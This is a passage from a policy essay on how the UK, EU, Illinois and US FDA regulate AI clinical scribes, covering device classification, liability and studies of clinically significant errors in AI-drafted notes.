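This seems right, and it means the premise can hold without any claim about what goes on inside the model. The doctors who wrote the training notes chose their words with diagnoses in mind. A model that imitates them uses their sense of what is relevant to summarise a patient they never met, and it may do so badly if the patient has a rare condition.

NHS England's advice fits this view better than its official position does. The organisation warns that a scribe could mistake a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis. It also wants suppliers to have guardrails that make users less likely to instruct a scribe to suggest diagnoses or "identify missing consultation components", especially if the scribe is not a registered device. Deciding what is missing from a consultation requires some idea of what the patient might have. Yet the MHRA allows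 an administrative product to flag potentially missing data.

The British doctors Hassey and Gooch (2026), in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*, go further and call it a category error to treat documentation as passive data capture. Gooch has stopped using his own AI scribe. Their examples of what a microphone misses include a husband or wife who answers for the patient and a patient who has dressed with unusual care for the appointment. A GP who has known a family for years also interprets today's complaint in light of that history, none of which is in the audio. Hassey and Gooch accept that the GP in the room still has this information, but later readers of the record will lack it, including the same GP some months afterwards.

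They also complain that AI notes are too long, and add to records in which doctors already struggle to find the facts that matter. A note can be too long and still leave out too much, if it reports everything said about the knee but omits what made the doctor uneasy.

Some omissions are deliberate. In an essay that Ursin and Salloch discuss, the primary care doctor Gordon Schiff objects that scribes drop the "chitchat" from which a doctor learns how a patient lives. Vendors advertise this as a benefit. Ursin and Salloch reply that clinical notes have always been selective and that few doctors ever wrote down the pleasantries. They are more concerned that doctors and patients may start to tailor their conversation to the record, saying less of what they expect the software to leave out. They cite no study that has observed this.

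### What it means to take part

Hassey and Gooch cite American audit data from some 100 million consultations, in which doctors spent a third of their time in the record system reviewing the chart, more than they spent writing notes. This does not show that the reading changed their decisions. A doctor may ask the patient the important questions again, or trust a blood test over a colleague's notes.

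The Royal College of Physicians argues that when summaries inform diagnosis, treatment or coding, the software provides "decision support in all but name", but it gives no examples. Tortus' *How to buy AVT* (2026), written by the chief executive of a company that makes a scribe, reports that clinicians often tell the company they acted on something they had forgotten but the software had recorded, typically a secondary matter such as a high blood pressure reading. This is a vendor's anecdote that flatters its product, but the mechanism is plausible. If a note can prompt a doctor to treat a high reading, omitting the reading can leave it untreated.

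Even if all three premises are broadly true, the conclusion depends on what "takes part" means. When a patient speaks only Polish, an interpreter chooses every English word the doctor hears, and a poor choice can lead to the wrong diagnosis. Nobody says the interpreter has diagnosed anything, but hospitals still have good reason to use a trained interpreter rather than a relative, because the work takes skill and affects the diagnosis.

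The argument shows that summarising is skilled clinical work which somebody should hold to a standard, but not that the software has made a diagnosis or that device law is the right source for the standard. Megan Prictor takes a similar middle position in conference slides on Australian policy. She thinks the regulator's description of scribes as "simply record keeping tools" suggests a misunderstanding, because scribes analyse and interpret conversations even if they give no advice on diagnosis or treatment.

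### Human scribes, trainees and textbooks

The obvious objection to this view is that people other than the doctor have long selected what goes into notes, and nobody regulated them as medical devices. Ursin and Salloch deal with this too quickly. They describe a human scribe as a "recorder under supervision" and an AI scribe as an agent that selects and rearranges information, but human scribes do that too. The better distinction in their comparison is scale, since one vendor's idea of relevance can shape the notes of thousands of doctors.

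The comparison with trainees is less helpful to defenders of the administrative view. When a medical student examines a patient and writes up the history, a senior doctor reads it partly to judge the student's reasoning. If the student leaves out that the patient's chest feels tight on the stairs, the senior doctor will treat the omission as an error of judgment. Medical schools already regard summarising a patient's history as clinical judgment, and let beginners do it under supervision. This supports the critics' premises, but it also supports the other side's remedy, because the safeguard for a student's note is review by a qualified person. That person, though, can usually ask the patient again, and can question the student about what is missing.

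The MHRA instead replies that a tool such as an electronic textbook can influence a decision without having a medical purpose. It draws on its older guidance, under which software that only supplies reference information might not count as a medical device, because clinicians ultimately rely on their own knowledge.

The MHRA's reasoning works for textbooks, because a doctor who reads an odd claim about naproxen can compare it with what she has learned about the drug. But if the note leaves out that the man with the sore knee mentioned his chest a month ago, she can't work that out from medical knowledge. The GP who held the consultation can check the draft against memory, so the reasoning holds fairly well for her. It is much less convincing for the next doctor, who was not there.

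Still, the MHRA is applying a statute that classifies products by their maker's intention, and the critics have not shown that it misread the statute. Their case is stronger as a criticism of the law itself. The Royal College of Physicians comes close to making that criticism when it objects that similar products may face different rules because of how companies market them.

Ursin and Salloch also concede that it would be simplistic to equate typing with reasoning. A doctor freed from typing may listen better and think harder about the diagnosis. They want to protect the part of writing in which the doctor pulls information together, commits to a provisional view and notices gaps. They suggest that a scribe should prompt the doctor to confirm or refine the key assessments instead of filling them in. They would also keep the patient's own words for a limited period, with consent, so that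 patient and doctor can check the note against them. Both proposals would reduce the software's part in the judgment without requiring a decision on whether it is a device. However, the prompts would take up some of the time that clinicians bought the software to save, and Ursin and Salloch warn about alert fatigue.

### What NHS England required in 2025

For about fifteen months, NHS England's rules for scribes came close to the critics' view. Its guidance of 27 April 2025 tied medical device status to summarising. As Analinkumar and McCarron explain in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, a briefing from the law firm Burges Salmon, a scribe would be a medical device if it produced anything other than a verbatim transcript and health professionals used the result for a medical purpose. Adding the result to the patient's record could count as such use. On this reading, a product's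 status depended on what readers did with the text, whereas under the 2026 guidance it depends on what the maker claims.

According to the same briefing, NHS England's position followed earlier MHRA guidance on digital mental health products, which treated software as a device if it summarised consultations that then went into the electronic record. The MHRA therefore once held a position close to the one it now rejects. Another law firm, Mills & Reeve, described the usual test for borderline software as whether it merely replaces a paper system or does something with the data that could influence treatment. The firm thought a tool that summarised a conversation "may already be" a device.

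In June 2025 NHS England's chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, issued a national notice about non-compliant AI scribes. The Medical Republic's *NHS drops 'medical device' bomb on AI scribes in UK* reports that any product generating summaries now needed to be registered as Class I, the lowest medical device class. Rik Renard, a product lead at the health software company Swordfish, saw no alternative to device rules once scribes got deeper into clinical work, but called it "crazy" to define summarisation as a medical device. HSJ (2026), a trade publication covering the NHS, adds that products with more advanced functions, such as generating diagnoses or management plans, needed Class IIa. The national register of suppliers, which opened in January 2026, also required at least Class I.

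The critics' argument also suggests that Class I, the lowest class, is too low if summarising is part of diagnosis. A company can put itself in Class I by registering with the MHRA and keeping a technical file. Tortus, which holds a higher certificate, says Class I had become a label with no visible substance, and it welcomes the end of the requirement.

Compliance also seems to have been poor. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* surveyed about 120 scribe products. It found only nine that explicitly claimed Class I status, and definitely located only six of those on the MHRA's register.

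NHS England dropped the requirement on 29 July 2026, the day the MHRA published its guidance. The change means that device law no longer requires the maker of a plain summarising scribe to monitor it after sale, investigate problems and report serious incidents to the MHRA, including events that might have led to a death but did not. The maker must still meet the NHS's clinical safety standard for digital products, which applies whether or not the product is a device.

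Buyers must now do much of the remaining work. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to health service leaders signed jointly with the MHRA, lists 18 arrangements that boards should check are in place. Organisations need a process for noticing new functions that might change a product's regulatory status, and contracts that let them audit the supplier, including when the underlying AI model changes. A large hospital can perhaps manage this. The Royal College of Physicians objects that individual clinicians and hospitals will bear more of the responsibility when a note is wrong, whereas device rules would have made the manufacturer share it.

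Anne Kinderlerer, the college's lead for clinical digital health, wants scribes to become part of a "genuinely agentic AI system" that helps doctors order the right tests. She fears that light regulation now will lead to failures, a loss of confidence and harsher rules later. So the college wants device status for scribes partly because it hopes they will do more than write notes. This position is coherent, but it is less purely about summaries than the phrase "inference machines" suggests.

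### The companies that want to be regulated

Some vendors agree with the college, and they have a commercial interest in doing so. Tortus says that in June 2026 it became the first maker of an ambient scribe to obtain British Class IIa certification, which took two years and cost about £1.5 million. By its count, it was the only one of the 24 suppliers on NHS England's register with that certificate. Its chief executive declares the conflict of interest and advises hospitals to buy a Class IIa product. If every hospital did, most of Tortus's competitors would face a review that takes 12 to 18 months.

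The conflict does not make the argument wrong. The same article fairly sets out the opposing case, including that high costs favour well-funded companies, and replies that people cannot stay vigilant over software that is right most of the time. But the industry is not united. The trade body techUK welcomed the clarity of the MHRA's guidance in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026).

### Europe's unsettled position

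European Union law begins with nearly the same test as British law. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whether software counts as a medical device also depends on the purpose its maker intends. The regulation's preamble excludes general-purpose software, even when people use it in health care. Because Northern Ireland follows the EU rules, a company selling the same scribe in Belfast and Birmingham has to consider both systems.

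Under the EU's official guidance on software, MDCG 2019-11, software that only stores, archives, communicates or does simple searches of data is not a medical device. A scribe that turns a conversation into a clinical note does more than this, but that alone does not make it a device. Software that creates or modifies medical information may be a device if a medical purpose governs the change. Altering how data look, for cosmetic reasons or compatibility, does not readily count. Purpose is the right test, but the guidance leaves room for disagreement about whether a scribe's purpose is medical. Critics can argue that only a medical purpose could explain why a summary keeps the patient's chest tightness and drops remarks about the weather, while a maker can answer that the software's purpose is to save typing.

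Rule 11 of the Regulation determines the class of software that counts as a device. Software belongs in class IIa or higher if its maker intends it to provide "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". All other software falls into class I, except software that monitors the body's processes. A clinical note seems to be information used for such decisions, so anyone who accepts the critics' third premise will find it hard to argue that software that writes notes belongs in class I.

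Tandem Health's *Why AI scribes need to fall under EU MDR* (2025), another vendor's article, argues that a scribe becomes a device when its drafts enter the health record, but belongs in class I as long as its purpose is administrative support and it provides no information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions. This is hard to defend because, if the drafts inform no such decisions, it is unclear what medical purpose makes the scribe a device, and if they do, Rule 11 points to class IIa. Tandem's own scribe is in class I. The company also calls the European CE mark an external validation, although makers of ordinary class I software declare their own conformity. Its evidence that regulators were moving towards its view included NHS England's 2025 guidance, which has since changed.

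A scribe's device class also matters under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. As Tandem described the rules in September 2025, a scribe in class IIa or above counts as high-risk and needs an outside assessment, while a class I scribe does not.

The Act has an exemption that does not cover the drafting of ordinary consultation notes, although its wording seems to fit scribes. It removes high-risk status from a system that performs a narrow procedural task, or a task preparatory to an assessment, and does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a procedural task. But the exemption applies only to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The health uses on that list include emergency triage and deciding eligibility for public health services, but not drafting ordinary consultation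 notes. The exemption is therefore unavailable to a scribe that is high-risk because of its device class, and a scribe outside both categories is not high-risk in the first place.

The wording is still relevant to the dispute. European lawmakers accepted that preparing a file can be harmless, but only if it does not materially influence the decision. Anyone who defended scribes by calling their work a "preparatory task" would have to show that it does not materially influence clinical decisions, and critics argue that it does.

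### Illinois puts therapy notes in a category of their own

The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which Illinois passed in August 2025, places record-keeping in a category between paperwork and clinical decisions. The law governs the use of AI by licensed professionals who provide therapy. Scheduling, billing and general messages about logistics count as "administrative support", while preparing and maintaining client records, including therapy notes, counts as "supplementary support". AI may help with both if the professional keeps full responsibility for the output. It may not make independent therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic communication with clients or detect their emotions or mental states.

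Illinois law therefore treats drafting a therapy note as supplementary support, a category separate from both administrative work and therapeutic decisions. This is close to what the argument about relevance can actually support. If a therapist uses AI for supplementary support and records or transcribes the session, the client must first receive written notice of the AI's use and purpose, and must consent. These requirements don't apply to using AI to book the next appointment.

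The law has limits as a model for the rest of medicine. It applies only to therapy, where what the client says is most of the evidence and the case for treating notes as clinical is unusually strong. It also relies on professional review as heavily as the MHRA does, since it allows AI to generate even a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. Its extra duties for recorded sessions concern notice and consent, which protect clients from being recorded without their knowledge but do not prevent the software from leaving out what they said.

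## The view that oversight should follow risk and not the label

On a third view, oversight should depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. What to call a scribe's work, which the other two sides have argued about, is secondary. A tool that only transcribes would need little oversight, and one that orders tests would need a great deal. Two summarising scribes with the same functions and error rate would need the same amount, even if one company advertised better diagnosis and the other advertised less typing.

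People who hold this view can agree with the Royal College of Physicians that a summary influences care, and with the MHRA that influence alone does not make software a medical device. They can also welcome that influence, as long as someone has tested the product for its influence on care.

### Scribes that are meant to influence care

The chief executive of Tortus writes that the company intends to influence clinical work by suggesting diagnoses, preparing orders and checking prescriptions for interactions. He thinks it is wrong to claim that scribes have no effect on care, and wants an outside body to examine that effect before a product goes on sale. His company sells a certified scribe, so it could benefit from such a requirement, but stating the aim openly is more candid than selling a summariser and adding a diagnosis feature a year later.

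He also argues that a company cannot later add decision support to an uncertified scribe, because nobody has shown that the scribe's notes are accurate. The misleading note from the knee consultation, for example, describes an unfit man with a stiff knee, and nothing in it would lead diagnostic software to suggest angina. But a company could get the missing evidence by testing the scribe and the new function together when it adds the function. That test would have to start with the conversation rather than the note, because the note may be inaccurate.

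### The AI Airlock workshop

In the MHRA's AI Airlock programme, companies and officials use real products to work through the problems of regulating medical AI. On 5 February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop on how to define what such a product is for. Its published account, *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, records the delegates' views and states on its first page that it is not MHRA policy. The delegates came from the MHRA, NHS England, the health service's assessment body NICE, companies, universities and clinical practice, and included patient representatives. The PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, helped run the workshop and led the drafting of the account.

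The delegates discussed two products built on large language models. Tortus made a scribe, which it had at that time declared a Class I device. The online clinic Numan offers a health coach called Nu as a wellness tool and wanted to extend it to explain customers' blood test results.

The delegates' task for Tortus was to find the exact point at which documentation becomes decision support, because crossing it would probably move the product into a higher class. They did not find it. They made more progress on Nu, which they thought might cross the boundary when it used someone's own medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or was claimed to do so. This test doesn't help much with scribes, which handle the patient's own medical data from the start of the consultation. It leaves open whether they do so in order to diagnose or treat, which was the original disagreement.

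The delegates also considered a product's wording. They thought software that told a user "You have this disease" would probably be a device, but that "You may have this disease" leaves the decision to the user and does not suggest a device. Yet they also thought that disclaimers and a manufacturer's stated intentions are not enough, and that what the product does and the risk it poses should determine its status. These opinions are hard to reconcile, because a "may" that the company has programmed into every sentence works much like a disclaimer.

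The delegates mainly proposed that the MHRA classify these products by the risk their outputs pose to patients, rather than concentrating only on how the model works. An error about a patient's allergies, for example, matters more than most other errors in a summary. They also pointed out that a low error rate can still affect many people. If one note in a thousand contained a serious error and doctors used the scribe for 100,000 consultations a week, there would be a hundred serious errors a week. They thought that Tortus's closer connection to electronic records made its potential errors more severe, although the text it produces might be the same. They complained that classification rules, which have historically concentrated on physical harm, take no specific account of indirect effects such as an extra diagnosis later on.

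The delegates also described a "reliance bias paradox", in which a clinician who finds that a scribe is usually right may stop checking its notes, so the check protects patients less. In an invented example, a scribe makes an error in one note in ten and the doctor catches nine out of ten errors, so one note in a hundred enters the record with an error. The company then improves the software until only one note in fifty is wrong, but the doctor has relaxed and now catches only half the errors. One note in a hundred still enters the record with an error, despite the better software.

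The delegates raised this as a possibility and reported no measurements of it. If it happens, it weakens the administrative view. It also complicates the view that oversight should follow risk, because nobody could work out the risk by examining the software alone.

For products close to the boundary, the workshop proposed a "Disqualification Statement", in which a company would publicly explain why it thinks its product is not a medical device and how it prevents the product from acquiring medical functions. This would help hospitals, which could compare each update with the statement. But the MHRA would not enforce it, because the products would not be devices, and a company willing to mislead buyers in a brochure could mislead them in the statement too. The delegates also wanted some light mechanism for making every product used in health care visible, whether or not it is a device. They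 asked the MHRA to reconsider how it registers Class I devices, since companies can pass registration off as a mark of quality.

Less than six months later, the MHRA's guidance on scribes kept intended purpose as the test.

### The FDA's two axes

The US FDA works out a similar idea in more detail in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026 with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposal for new policy, and the FDA leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it describes.

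The FDA suggests placing each function of a product on a chart with two axes. The first is what the function does and how independently it does it, and the second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm briefing, lists four positions on the first axis. The examples in the right-hand column apply these positions to the knee consultation and are not the FDA's.

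| Position | What the software might do about the chest tightness |
|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Include it in the summary |
| Informational, action-directing | Tell the GP that the patient needs an ECG this week |
| Action-taking, supervised by a professional | Prepare the ECG request and send it when the GP approves |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Book the ECG without asking anyone |

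Risk generally rises down the table, but the other axis can outweigh this. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, reports that the agency rates advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy as low risk and advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain as high risk, though both only provide information. Similarly, software that prescribed antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would pose less risk than software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

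The FDA treats wording more strictly than the Airlock delegates do. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), another law firm's account, an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive.

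A plain summary would sit at the mild end of the activity axis, but perhaps not low on the other axis. The FDA is considering a higher position for functions that measure something or process a signal, even though they don't direct anyone, because users often cannot check the result. The same reasoning seems to apply to a note that a second doctor reads a month after the consultation, since she cannot check it either.

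The activity axis is also hard to apply to scribes, because the amount of supervision depends on the clinician as well as the product. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for devices. The less a professional supervises the software, the more likely an error is to reach the patient. A doctor may read a scribe's notes line by line in the morning but sign them unread by late afternoon, when the software is almost unsupervised.

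The paper covers documentation tools only if they are medical devices. The FDA repeats in it that the agency regulates medical devices and not generative AI as such, and Hall Render lists clinical documentation among the uses that may fall outside the agency's powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA doesn't explain which features would make a product a device. The two axes therefore apply only after someone has decided that a product is a device. A company whose scribe falls outside the definition never has to place it on the chart, however serious its errors might be. Crowell nonetheless advises companies to reassess the status of any documentation tool that also generates clinical content.

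This leaves out a risk that the FDA has recognised for some time. In its account of the agency's thinking, Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, gives the example of a product that is designed to summarise a consultation but may generate a false diagnosis that nobody discussed. If oversight followed risk, the amount of testing a scribe needs would depend partly on that possibility, whatever its maker intended.

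For products that are devices, the FDA is considering tests modelled on the way doctors qualify. A company would first put the finished product, and not only the underlying model, through standard tests of safety and clinical skill. It would then confirm the results in conditions close to real care, for instance by running the software alongside clinicians without letting its output affect patients. WSGR, also a law firm, notes that the clinician and the software may sometimes need to be tested together. This would suit scribes well, because a trial could compare the notes that doctors sign after editing a draft with the notes they write themselves, and so measure the review step that every regulator relies on.

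Such rules may take a long time to arrive. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and did not publish the main guidance until years later. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the agency's authority over software that can do a doctor's job.

### What hospitals, doctors and companies asked for

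The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, published its report *GenAI*. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports using the two axes to think about risk. But in its letter of 19 October (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), it wants the FDA to decide first whether each function is a device, and to leave out software that Congress has excluded. It also objects to using the chart as an unofficial new system of device classes.

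Some of the Chamber's objections are practical. It finds no consistent basis for placing a product on either axis, and asks for worked examples. It also fears that sharp lines between categories would lead companies to design products around the lines instead of the risks. That concern is fair, and it applies equally to the present rules, which already give companies good reason to sell a summariser without mentioning diagnosis. The Chamber wants the FDA to take account of any person who reviews an output before a clinician acts on it. That would place most scribes low on the chart, but only if the reviewer actually checks the output.

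The American Medical Association (AMA) also wants oversight based on risk, which should protect patients while supporting responsible innovation. That principle doesn't settle who should evaluate the tools. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products.

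Hospitals and medical groups had said much the same in an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, according to MedTech Dive. The head of one manufacturers' association replied that models that do not change by themselves may need no special monitoring after sale. The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to apply any new standards only to AI-enabled medical devices, according to the trade magazine 24x7. That request is hard to reconcile with the wish to hold developers responsible, because if a scribe is not a device, FDA rules place no duties on its developer and the responsibility stays with the hospital.

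The medical technology industry and the professions already disagreed over how the FDA should regulate generative AI before the paper appeared. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that the trade association AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted new procedures for the technology.

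### Who answers for a wrong note

Suppose the first GP signs the misleading note about the knee. A month later the second GP sees no mention of chest symptoms, prescribes more naproxen, and the patient has a heart attack. The first GP is the easiest person to blame, because she signed the note. The second GP relied on a colleague's signed note, as doctors are meant to. The practice chose the scribe and decided how long its doctors had to check each draft. The developer made the software that left out the symptom, and only the developer can correct the fault for its other users.

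Castro (2026), in *AI in clinical documentation*, describes a similar situation in an American hospital, where a senior doctor signs a polished progress note that he mostly did not write. Castro asks who is accountable for the note's reasoning if the patient deteriorates that night. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) describes doctors as being in a "no-win" position because they are accountable for AI-assisted decisions that they may not fully understand. The difficulty with a scribe is slightly different, because the doctor understands the note but may not notice what is missing from it.

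In a letter of July 2026, NHS England made users responsible for reviewing and approving anything a scribe generates before they rely on it, and made boards responsible for clear lines of accountability. Tortus argues that buying a certified device spreads the liability, because the manufacturer is legally responsible for how it performs. This is partly true, but the company also describes human verification as a certified condition of its product's intended purpose. A doctor who signed without reading would therefore be using the product outside its conditions, and the manufacturer would probably rely on that in its defence. Certification gives the manufacturer more duties, but it is less clear how much it relieves the doctor of liability.

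The manufacturer's duties still matter to the buyer, who otherwise has to do much of the same work. Tortus compares the 18 arrangements in the letter with what certification already covers, and claims there are differences between them.

| Task | If the scribe is not a device | If the scribe is certified in Class IIa |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing how often it makes errors | Buyer relies on the supplier's own figures | Maker measures, and an outside body verifies |
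| Spotting updates that change its status | Buyer | Maker, with outside review of significant changes |
| Reporting incidents | No statutory route | Maker must report to the MHRA |
| Limiting over-reliance | Buyer designs its own controls | Maker tests for it, and an outside body reviews the tests |
| Monitoring after adoption | Buyer sets up a permanent function | Maker, with a yearly audit |

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of certified products, because the maker of an uncertified scribe must still meet the NHS's clinical safety standard, which gives a hospital some safety work to build on. Tortus estimates that assessing a product properly would take a hospital two or three full-time staff and outside help, at a six-figure annual cost that may exceed the price of the software. It lists the roles needed, such as a clinical safety officer and a data analyst, but does not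 price them separately, and hospitals have reason to treat a vendor's estimate with caution. The argument about duplication is stronger, because more than 200 NHS trusts and thousands of general practices would each be examining products that an outside body could examine once, and they would be doing so without access to the model.

Central review could not replace all of this work, because a scribe that performs well in a quiet clinic may do badly on a noisy ward or with a strong local accent. According to RAPS, the informatics professor Peter Elkin said at an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024 that local governance was probably more important than national governance, since values are often local. Other panel members debated whether manufacturers or health systems should be accountable.

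Buyers in England may soon have more information about AI scribes. Tortus reports that the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which examines risks to patients across the English health service, has begun investigating these tools, particularly in acute hospital care for adults. One of its reasons is that the routes for recognising and reporting incidents involving AI are not yet mature enough to show whether new risks are being detected.

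### Difficulties with grading by risk

A scribe is hard to grade because it has no single use. The same product may write notes about an ingrown toenail and a possible heart attack in one morning, and an omission that is trivial in the first note could be fatal in the second. If regulators grade the scribe by the worst harm it could do, nearly every scribe lands at the top of the consequences axis and the chart no longer separates them. If they grade it by the average consultation, the result barely reflects rare but dangerous cases, such as a patient with a sore knee who also mentions chest tightness. Regulators could partly solve this by grading parts of the note separately, with stricter tests for allergies, medicines and symptoms that suggest an emergency. This follows from what the Airlock delegates said about allergies. But somebody would still have to draw up the list, and the chest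 tightness would be on it only if the software or the tester identified it as a possible sign of an emergency.

Many effects also appear only when doctors use the product. The reliance paradox is one, since no laboratory test of a new scribe can show how carefully a doctor will read its notes after thousands of them. The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for a decline in performance. Innolitics, which sells such monitoring, strongly favours this approach because a study before launch tests only one version of the software. Lenz is doubtful because the FDA has suggested the same approach for other devices but has been reluctant to follow it in practice.

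AI scribes would be hard to monitor for omissions. An independent clinician can find an omission only by comparing the note with the conversation, and many systems delete the recording. Health services would have to keep a sample of recordings for longer, with patients' consent, and accept the risk to privacy.

Certification is also expensive, and the cost falls hardest on small companies. A start-up may not have the £1.5 million that Tortus spent on its certificate. The Airlock delegates thought that the complexity of the existing rules was already a significant barrier for new manufacturers, and Innolitics warns that the cost of producing evidence before sale can bankrupt a company. Tortus's chief executive replies that "the barrier is the point", but the barrier also keeps out safe products whose makers cannot afford the paperwork. A scheme that matched evidence to risk should require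 less evidence for a plain summariser than for a scribe that suggests treatment.

Strict rules can also push users toward less regulated tools. The Airlock delegates worried that if companies restricted what regulated products could do, people would turn to general-purpose chatbots with fewer limits. They were thinking mainly of patients, but doctors have the same option. Most British GPs who use scribes already use one that their practice did not commission, so a rule that delayed approved scribes or made them less useful could lead more doctors to use software that no hospital or regulator has looked at.

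## Whether AI drafts change the clinical content of the record

All three views depend on assumptions about how often AI drafts contain errors and how serious those errors are. Since the start of 2025, several research teams have compared AI notes with the conversations they record. They found errors that could change a diagnosis or treatment, but their estimates of how common these errors are vary widely, partly because they counted them differently.

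### What an error does to the next decision

Researchers usually sort errors by form. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, use four classes: omissions, additions, wrong output, and text that is irrelevant or in the wrong place. These classes are easy to apply, but they count a missing allergy and a missing remark about a holiday as the same kind of error. An error's importance to the patient depends on what a doctor who trusts the note will do next. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, come closer to measuring this by calling an error major if it could change diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked doctors to rate from 0 to 5 how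 much harm the errors in their own drafts could cause.

An omission from an AI draft can remove a later clinician's reason to investigate. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, one draft left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication, and the doctor rated the error 4. Weight loss with fatigue can be an early sign of cancer, and a colleague who had only the note would not know to look for it. Another draft left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed, an error that scored 5.

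Invented content can make later doctors think a patient has a problem that the patient does not have. One draft in the same pilot wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes. Doctors who believed it might order needless tests, or blame new numbness in the feet on diabetes and not look for other causes. Invented content can also falsely reassure doctors. In a consultation that Fox and colleagues used, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and one scribe recorded that the clinician had given this advice. The next doctor would have no reason to raise the subject.

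A scribe can also record history as examination, so that something the patient reported looks like something a clinician saw. In the comparison by Fox and colleagues, some drafts of telephone calls included a physical examination. During one of these calls, the clinician had said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the draft recorded a description of the rash as an examination finding. In another consultation, a temperature that the patient had taken at home appeared among the clinical measurements, as 13.7°C instead of 37°C. An error that obvious would make a reader suspicious, but a plausible number would not. A doctor who thinks a colleague has already examined a rash may see less need to examine it again.

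Errors about drugs and allergies affect treatment more directly. Fox and colleagues found a note that replaced ibuprofen, which a patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and a scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin early for a suspected heart attack, so this error could lead them to withhold it. The reverse mistake is also dangerous. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), a test of a scribe that uses video as well as sound, reports a case in which the software recorded an allergy to prawns as "no known allergies".

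Finally, a scribe can record a plan as carried out when the clinician withdrew it or had only proposed it. Fox and colleagues describe a clinician who proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately switched to a wrist brace. One note still read "Thumb spica applied". Anyone who sees the patient's arm will spot that mistake. A scribe also recorded an ECG as performed in clinic that day when reception still had to find a slot for it, and that error is harder to notice. In the knee consultation, a similar error could mean that nobody booked the test and the next GP assumed it had shown nothing alarming.

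Omitted symptoms, invented conditions and false examinations can affect diagnosis, while errors about drugs, allergies and plans mostly affect treatment. Other errors have almost no clinical importance. Doctors in the pilot gave a low rating to a draft that included a patient's ability to use a computer. When a patient's name was inaudible, a scribe inserted "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. An invented name is unlikely to affect care because a clinic normally knows who its patient is. The importance of a date depends on the condition. If a patient says a pain began yesterday and the note gives a calendar date, this usually does no harm, but doctors treating a stroke need to know exactly when it started.

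### One note in three

Fox and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to count such errors across products. They ran 142 consultations through three unnamed scribes. Of these, 57 were mock British GP consultations between real clinicians and actors, and 45 came from an American collection of simulated clinic visits. The team wrote the other 40, and in 30 of them planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Two products processed audio. The third received a transcript and wrote each note in two formats, bringing the total to 565 notes.

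The team then looked for errors in two steps. In the discovery step, an AI model compared every note with its transcript twelve times. In each of the first eleven passes, it looked for one particular kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the twelfth it looked for any other errors. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep.

In the refutation step, two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, tried to disprove each of the 5,898 candidates. They were instructed to reject any candidate they defensibly could, and to reject when in doubt. When they disagreed, a third model decided. About one in ten candidates (618) survived.

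The 618 surviving findings came from 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Several passes could find the same mistake, so the findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors, but this double counting does not affect the share of notes. The largest group was 111 findings about allergies and medicines, followed by 93 about invented names and sexes. Another 53 were diagnoses that the clinician had stated aloud but the note left out, all from one product. History written as examination accounted for 42.

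Verified failures appeared in 18.3% of notes on the scenarios with planted details, compared with 43.4% of notes on the mock GP consultations, so the planted details did not inflate the headline figure. All three products had failures, with the share of affected notes ranging from 21.3% to 42.3%. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products because the products did not all receive the consultation in the same form.

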